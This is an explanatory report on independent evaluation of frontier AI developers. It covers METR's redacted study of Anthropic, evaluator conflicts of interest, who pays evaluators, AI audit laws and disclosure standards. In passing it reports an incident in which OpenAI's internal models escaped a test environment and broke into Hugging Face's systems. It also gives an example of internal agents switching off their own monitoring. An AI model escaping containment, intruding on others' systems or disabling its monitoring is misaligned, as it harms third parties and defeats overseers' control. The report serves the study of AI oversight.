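Readers know from the notice and the table that METR had evidence beyond the AECI results, but they can't judge how good that evidence was. Without the notice and the table, they might have taken the AECI results for METR's whole case and dismissed the conclusion as poorly supported.

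METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it all together. Another team might well have read it differently, so it probably matters a good deal that readers have to trust one group's reading.

NIST also keeps its test photographs secret, but people already agree on how to measure face recognition errors, whereas there is no settled method for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly argues that the science of assessing the risk of losing control of AI is too immature for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It was published six weeks before METR's assessment,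 and its argument applies to that assessment too.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing details that speed it up would add to the danger. But the same details are worth a great deal to Anthropic's competitors, so the company would have wanted to keep them secret even if it had no concern about safety. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence would have helped another developer.

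METR has sometimes been able to vouch for redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the complete and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's report and judged the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, however, it reported Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's own work but did not endorse that reason. It also wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

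Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged on the day of publication that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

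Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report. He also suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Members of Congress would need technical advisers to understand it, and the public might still not see it, but METR would no longer be the only outside organisation to have read the evidence.

### Friends at the companies

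METR's access doesn't help much if METR is reluctant to use it against a developer. Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published seven weeks before the assessment came out. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

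METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be too conflicted to audit it, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

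Friendships can affect a report without anyone being dishonest, because evaluators may read an ambiguous result more generously when they trust the person who explained it. This could easily have happened in the Anthropic study, where much of the evidence was ambiguous and some of it came from interviews. METR could reduce the problem by keeping people with close ties to a company off its assessments of that company. This is harder when few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another.

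METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that these ties make it lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found that this acceleration was probably under way.

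Anthropic opened its internal data to METR three months after that review, so METR didn't lose access for criticising the company publicly. But this is one company's behaviour over less than a year, when Anthropic wanted to look open to scrutiny. METR published its findings shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). A finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast might have pleased some investors, so it is weaker evidence of METR's independence than the criticism of the August report.

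METR's mission could also bias it in the opposite direction, toward alarming results, because they make its work look more important. It exists to give early warning that people might lose control of AI, and it told donors that their money would help it track whether AI was speeding up its own development. However, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and people who are looking for a particular result don't usually predict a much smaller one beforehand.

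Another objection is that METR has too few staff. It lists about 25 technical staff, and in the past year it has also worked on models from several other developers. The equivalent of two and a half people can analyse a set of records in eleven weeks, but they can't watch everything that happens at a large company, and they would depend on its staff to tell them which records exist. The new donations should let METR hire more people, but it would still depend on the company's staff for this information.

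Gyges is most convincing about authority. A bank can't expel its supervisor for asking awkward questions, because the supervisor's powers come from the law. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR in, could refuse its requests, and can end the arrangement. METR can publish its conclusions and, under its current rules, tell readers when redactions matter, which gives Anthropic some reason not to obstruct it. But METR can't demand a document or order the company to stop training a model.

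These limits make METR a poor substitute for a regulator, as Gyges argues, but they matter less if its job is to inform the public. The finding about the August report required access to the private version and permission to publish, but no legal power.

Other developers have not yet matched this access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise as Amodei, to give evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

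## Accenture at Anthropic: who should pay the evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic hired Accenture, a large consultancy, to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, whereas METR, another of its evaluators, takes no money from Anthropic. Accenture already had a lot of other business with Anthropic, and Anthropic said it would be better if the money for the evaluation came from another source.

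### The September agreement

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the agreement on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work, so the figure isn't simply Accenture's fee.

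Accenture will run the tests and Anthropic will pay for them. Anthropic said many other details were still being worked out, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

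The two companies were already close partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's chief executive called this the company's largest deployment ever. They also planned to sell products together to banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest jointly in a centre for designing new ones.

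Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt Claude. If Faculty, its subsidiary, found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture would have a harder time selling the model. Bommasani and colleagues define independence as having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, and Accenture has both kinds.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a stricter standard in an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that evaluate AI. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to use evaluators that have no "other significant commercial business with them". The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but the company clearly fails this condition. It would probably also exclude Artificial Analysis, which sells private tests to AI companies and whose chief executive signed the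 letter in a personal capacity.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it disclosed the payment and that someone has to pay. Accenture also knows how large businesses use AI, which a small research group may not. Accenture is too big to depend on this contract. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total.

A firm's size protects its independence less than it seems to. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The partners who handled Enron depended on the client far more than the firm did. The same could be true of Faculty, or of the Accenture executives who run the joint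 business with Anthropic.

Much of the argument since September has been about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced METR's access and said it was in early talks with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators is an improvement because readers can compare the conclusions of one that Anthropic pays with those of one it doesn't. This works only if both examine the same question and publish what they find.

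### What an embedded evaluator would do

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how such arrangements could work. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, including access to internal systems, documents and staff. They would check whether the company's monitoring catches harmful actions by its AI agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned throughout their development.

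Under this proposal, the evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer didn't resolve would go to its board or a similar body and, as the system matured, to the government.

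Practice is still far from this. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026, investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise when it presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

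Who pays an evaluator matters more when the evaluator is permanently based at the company. An evaluator that stays for years learns how the company works and can notice changes that a short-term evaluator would miss. But it also gets used to the company's way of thinking and has more to lose if the contract ends.

### How payment can bias an honest evaluator

A developer that pays for an evaluation usually also chooses the evaluator, decides whether to hire it again and sets the scope of the work. Each of these choices can bias the results even if everyone involved is honest.

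A developer that chooses its evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the true chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards is 20%. Five evaluators estimate such risks honestly, but some are consistently stricter than others, so their estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the developer knows their past work and hires the most lenient, the published estimate will on average be about 14%. A developer on Arena benefits in the same way when it publishes the best of several versions, except that there it selects the model and here it selects the evaluator.

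Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors in this way. A developer may do this unintentionally, by preferring an evaluator that seems "constructive" or easy to work with.

An evaluator that hopes to have its contract renewed has a financial reason to avoid a harsh report. Suppose a contract brings in $40 million a year and has three years left, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it from 5% to 15%. The report then costs the evaluator $12 million in expected revenue, even if the client never threatens anything. Accenture would also be risking its joint business with Anthropic.

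Few evaluators would falsify a result for this, but much of their work is judgement. They have to decide whether a model's strange action was a fault or a misunderstanding, and whether a weakness belongs in the summary or the appendix. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment on such decisions, in which 139 professional auditors reviewed the same ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for an outside party. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. Nobody in the experiment stood to gain money, so real payments could well have a larger effect.

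A developer that controls the scope of an evaluation can get a misleading report in which every sentence is true. If it asks the evaluator to test only whether the public can misuse its chatbot, the report won't mention that the company's internal agents can switch off their own monitoring. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Evaluators have also complained of very short deadlines, which limit the scope just as effectively.

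Control over scope doesn't depend on payment, as METR's unpaid work at Anthropic showed. Changing who pays would therefore remove some of these biases and leave others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private auditor licensed by the state. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

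They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants, about 20%, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
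- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. They therefore cleared at least 52 of every 59 plants that were over the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

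Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so better auditors joining doesn't explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat later began assigning auditors at random across the state.

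The repeated measurements probably mattered a lot, because an auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of being checked, would have only an 11% chance of escaping every check. But we can't tell from the trial how much each measure contributed, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and checks together. The trial is good evidence that the three measures work in combination, but much weaker evidence that changing who pays would be enough.

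### How far the result applies to AI

The trial tested the same kind of arrangement that Anthropic has with Accenture, in which the party under test selects and pays the tester. It showed that this arrangement can corrupt a whole market, even one with licensed auditors and a legal standard. There is no obvious reason why the same could not happen with AI evaluators.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat were small firms that few people outside the state had heard of, while Accenture would lose a great deal if clients found out that it had hidden a fault. But a false pollution reading is plainly dishonest, whereas an evaluator that gives a developer the benefit of the doubt may not notice. I expect less falsification in AI and more of this kind of leniency.

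The remedy is also harder to apply to AI. Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because it had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and few evaluators have the skills to examine them. The law also required the plants to accept an auditor, while an AI developer can refuse one.

The checks are the hardest part to reproduce. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Checks would work best on the measurable parts of an evaluation. For example, a second team could rerun a random fifth of Faculty's attacks on Claude's safeguards and publish how often it got the same result. This would catch careless or generous scoring, but not a scope that was too narrow from the start.

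### Who else could pay

The main alternatives differ in who selects the evaluator as well as in who bears the cost.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment, as with Accenture | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly, by a formula |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support, but the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors |
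| Government payment | A public body | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees |
| Licensed evaluators | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer |

**A pooled fund** comes closest to the Gujarat system. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their calculation, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

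The amounts under the formula now look modest. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year with Accenture, 4 to 20 times what one company would have contributed under the formula in 2025. A higher percentage would solve that. Keeping companies in a voluntary fund would be harder, since a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report could stop contributing. Developers might also agree on rules that suit all of them, such as a narrow list of approved tests.

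**Philanthropy** removes the contract between developer and evaluator, and it can raise substantial funding, as METR has shown. But donors can have ties to developers. The non-profit evaluator Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

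These donations were unrestricted, and some employees may give because they worry about what their employer is doing. Still, an evaluator that gets a third of its income from one company's staff has some reason to avoid upsetting them, and their ability to give may depend on the company's share price. METR refuses such donations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the broader criticism that many of the non-profit evaluators share donors, board members and former colleagues with one another and with the AI industry, so an evaluator can be independent of any single company and still have close ties to the industry.

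**Government payment** can come from fees on the regulated companies instead of general taxation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places resident inspectors in nuclear power plants, recovers most of its budget this way. The companies pay, but they can't choose the inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. This separates payment from control better than any of the voluntary arrangements, but it requires a law and a government that can hire people with the right skills. It also replaces commercial interests with political ones, which were the main worry about CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

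**Licensing** determines who is allowed to evaluate. A licensing body can reject evaluators that lack the skills or that a developer owns, and it can withdraw a licence for bad work. But if developers can choose and pay any licensed evaluator, they can still pick the most lenient one, as companies in Gujarat could with their licensed auditors.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore add a body that checks the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created that board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Congress also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though companies still pay their own auditors. A similar ban for AI would force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and at least some of its other work with the company.

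### Shares and job offers

Individual evaluators can have a financial interest even when their employer doesn't. Many people with the right skills have worked for an AI developer, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. If an evaluator still holds $5 million of shares in a developer, a report that lowered the company's value by 2% would cost that person $100,000.

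Anthropic favours a strict ban on such shares. The ban is easy to understand but could exclude the people who know the company best, at least until they can sell. One compromise would be to let shareholders evaluate only other companies, but someone with shares in Anthropic might still gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

Job offers are harder to police. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods so that people who leave a developer can't audit it straight away, and auditors can't immediately join a company they have just examined. American financial auditors already have to wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a client. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, but to stop evaluators from taking one developer's secrets to another.

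Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents an example to show what weak rules can miss. A man leaves an AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He no longer works at the company or owns any of it, but he has every reason to write a favorable report. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, would overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers like this one.

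Long cooling-off periods shrink a profession that is already short of people. An engineer who must wait two years before returning to industry may never become an evaluator. Requiring evaluators to report any job discussions immediately, and to step aside while those discussions last, would deal with the most direct conflict of interest while deterring far fewer people.

### What the law requires

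American legislators have so far focused more on who may evaluate AI than on who should pay for it. Several of their laws and bills use the term "independent verification organization" for a licensed or approved evaluator.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets an organisation apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, would-be verification organisations must have the designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one. A related measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Since evaluation remains voluntary, a developer that wants its model evaluated will presumably choose the evaluator and pay for the work, unless someone else offers to pay.

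Illinois goes further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a developer "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance. Retaining an auditor normally means hiring one, so the wording suggests the same arrangement that Anthropic has with Accenture and that failed in Gujarat. The audit is also narrower than an embedded evaluation. It covers whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor could do much of that without testing a model.

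Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. The law sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. Developers therefore don't approve the evaluators or choose the standards, which addresses two of the sources of bias. Whether the evaluators still depend on developers for money will depend on how the state arranges payment. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether such organisations would be useful, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

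The most demanding proposal is the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing would limit whom developers could hire, but on its own it wouldn't stop them from choosing the most lenient licensed organisation. Kalkar and colleagues treat payment as a separate design problem and ask how evaluators can be financially independent without burdening taxpayers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the answer.

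Members of Congress introduced the bill in July 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

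## AEF-1, STREAM and Evaluation Cards: what evaluators should disclose

Few laws yet govern who pays an AI evaluator or what it may publish, so readers depend mostly on what evaluators choose to disclose. They need facts about the evaluator, such as who paid it, and about the result, such as which version of the model it tested. Three voluntary schemes cover these facts. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals mainly with the evaluator and the terms of its work. The other two deal with results. STREAM is a checklist for chemical and biological tests, and Evaluation Cards is a system that collects published scores and shows what information is missing from them.

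### What AEF-1 requires

The forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025 as a standard with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR's staff also contributed, according to its *November 2025 progress report*.

SecureBio, which tests models' dangerous biological abilities and the safeguards around them, also helped write the standard. It has published its rules for access, conflicts of interest, autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information.

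AEF-1 requires evaluators to have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". What counts as sufficient depends on the test. An ordinary account is enough to test a chatbot's arithmetic, but testing how much a model could tell a bioterrorist requires a version without safety filters. SecureBio asks for that version and one close to what the public will get. It reports which versions it received and says when its access was too limited to judge something important.

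Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They describe three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it gave to different words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. They also count information and time as parts of access, and time is often short. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A report that mentions only "pre-release access" therefore omits the level of access, the information the evaluator received and the time it had.

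AEF-1 bars the developer from having "organizational or financial control" of the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose other potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and takes no money from others. It states in every public report which arrangement applied, and it never accepts payment that depends on the results.

Autonomy means the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the wording. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but the developers have no authority to remove results in order to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

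To make its methods transparent, SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the scaffold, tools and settings, the results, and the dates when it had access. It has also promised to state which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public.

Under the last heading, SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone cause harm. When it redacts, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise says near the top that, except where noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to METR's conclusions.

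SecureBio also has rules that go beyond AEF-1. It keeps holdout sets and regularly checks models' scores on them. Its tests contain canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work out which questions their model failed and train it on those. It publishes corrections, and issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

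That last rule has an exception. SecureBio publishes its own report for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it decides when that is. This is understandable for research on biological weapons, but it means readers can't tell whether SecureBio tested a model and published nothing.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

AEF-1 does not cover evaluators' past jobs or pending job offers, because the relevant checklist question applies only to those who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor.

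Bak-Coleman found three cases in which this mattered. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist was still marked "No". A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't show it. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to the company's safety report on GPT-4o later helped write Transluce's evaluation of the same model.

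The answers were probably correct given how AEF-1 words the question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. But someone who read only the checklist would not have learned about the talks.

The journal PNAS already asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers. Many evaluators would then have something to declare, but they could still do evaluations.

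AEF-1 bars control by the developer whose model is under test, but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival, which may gain from a harsh report. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, as one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on with the evaluation. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panellists with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

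These cases don't show how often evaluators break or sidestep the standard, because Bak-Coleman was looking for failures. There is little other evidence. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum named three early adopters, METR, SecureBio and Transluce, and all three had staff who helped write AEF-1. Organisations that help write a standard are the most likely to follow it. Evaluators also fill in the checklist themselves, so readers have to investigate to check an answer, as Bak-Coleman did.

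### STREAM: a checklist for results

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It focuses on the result rather than the evaluator, and covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is mainly for the reports that developers publish with new models, but outside evaluators can use it too.

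| Part of the report | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger that the test is relevant to, any scores that would confirm or rule out concern, and a sample question with a reply |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, how experts or others set the marking rules, who or what marked the replies, and how well the markers agreed |
| Set-up | The exact model version, the safety measures that were active, and how the tester tried to get the model's best performance |
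| Performance | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How well people did, who they were and how the tester recruited them, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for future models, the time available to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

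The question about which scores would confirm or rule out concern stops a developer from choosing the threshold after seeing the score. Suppose a model scores 45% on a virology test and its developer calls the risk low. If the developer had said beforehand that any score above 40%, the average for virologists, would be worrying, readers could see that the result contradicts that conclusion. The checklist also covers whether the developer registered its conditions in advance.

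Readers need to know which safety measures were active during a test because a model can score low by refusing to answer questions, as Claude Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond showed. On a biological weapons test, refusals could make a knowledgeable model look harmless, even though someone who bypassed the filters could still use its knowledge.

Changes to a familiar test can mislead readers too. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a public test about laboratory procedures, that required written answers instead of multiple choice. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic. That is probably true, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and readers can only know this if the report documents the change.

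STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test. A developer could follow every item and still use questions with wrong answers, though an honest account of its quality checks would at least make readers suspicious. The checklist also has no item on who paid for the test or who could block its publication, so readers need the information in AEF-1 as well.

### Evaluation Cards: what is missing from 101,843 results

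Checklists create work, and busy teams often don't fill them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) by collecting information that was already public. Their system combines benchmark descriptions, records of individual test runs and model details. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, according to the abstract (the main text gives 101,955).

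Each result gets a full path instead of a single name. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH refers to a run by Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark. The path also shows the part of the test and the scoring rule. Two scores that seem to contradict each other may have different paths.

The system then flags four kinds of problem:

- whether a record lacks the settings that someone would need to repeat the run
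- how much of the benchmark's documentation is missing
- who reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark carries
- whether scores from different set-ups or organisations disagree

It doesn't give grades. Readers can choose a technical or a plain-language view. When a setting is missing, the plain-language view shows a short sentence about what the tester didn't document.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on reply length from 95.6%. Every record for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation's plan and its limits.

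The benchmarks were also poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 pieces of information about each one, including its purpose and known limitations, and the median benchmark's documentation included about three of them (10.7%).

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators did. Both had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' records for these contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

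These figures probably make the reporting look worse than it is. Some of the records come from automatic copies of leaderboards, which may include a score without the footnote that explains it. Anthropic, for instance, has published how many runs it averaged and which tools it used on SWE-bench Verified, but such details are easily lost when someone copies the score into a database. A setting missing from the collected records may still have been published, though the effect is much the same for a reader who wants to compare many models.

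Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, either the developer or outside evaluators. Developer-only results were most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and much rarer on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Independent checks would help most on agent benchmarks, because those scores depend most on the set-up.

In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported a score in the same way (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the differences. In the earlier example of a model that scores 77% on 198 questions, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points only about 7% of the time. Different prompts, scaffolds and model versions are more likely explanations, but it is hard to tell which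 is responsible because the reports omit settings.

### A 72% score, written out in full

A reader who is told only that "model X scores 72%" can't tell whether that is good, whether a repeat of the test would give the same result, or whether the developer paid for the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists the minimum that any report should include: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including its margin of error), and possible conflicts of interest.

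Here is an invented disclosure for a rerun of a public benchmark, using that list and the standards above:

> We wanted to compare model X with its rivals on university-level chemistry. From 5 to 7 November 2026, we ran the version released on 3 November on all 400 questions of Benchmark B, which academic researchers wrote and anyone can read. We used the developer's public API at high reasoning effort and the default temperature, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply and no tools. Model X averaged 72% over four runs (95% interval: 68% to 76%). It refused 11 of 1,600 prompts, and we counted the refusals as wrong. The developer reports 75% but hasn't published its prompt. An outside review found errors in about 4% of the official answers, which we left unchanged. The model may have trained on these questions, and we didn't test for that. Our prompt, code and logs are on our website. A charitable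 foundation paid for the run. The developer gave us no money or free credits and didn't see the result before we published it. None of the staff involved has worked for an AI developer in the past four years or is discussing a job with one.

For a private test, the same score needs a different explanation:

> We wanted to know whether model X can solve chemistry problems it hasn't seen. We used the same version, dates and settings as for Benchmark B, but ran it on 150 questions that 12 chemists wrote for us. Two other chemists solved each question without seeing the answer, and we dropped any they disagreed on. A university laboratory then checked 30 of the remaining questions and found one error. Model X averaged 72% over four runs (95% interval: 66% to 78%) and didn't refuse any questions. Five working chemists averaged 58% with internet access. The developer has 100 of the questions, without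 the answers, and has agreed not to train on them. We sent the other 50 only through its API, under an agreement that it wouldn't store them. The model scored 73% on the 100 and 70% on the 50, a gap well within its margin of error of 13 points. We have published our scoring rules and three retired questions. The developer paid us $40,000 to cover our costs, regardless of the result. It read a draft and could ask us to remove confidential information, but not findings. We removed one sentence, which doesn't affect our conclusions. One of our staff left the developer 14 months ago and didn't work on this test.

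Both disclosures give the purpose, version, dates, settings, number of runs, margin of error, refusals and the evaluator's ties to developers. The payments and staff ties differ only because of how the example is set up. A customer can also pay for a rerun, and a charity can fund a private test.

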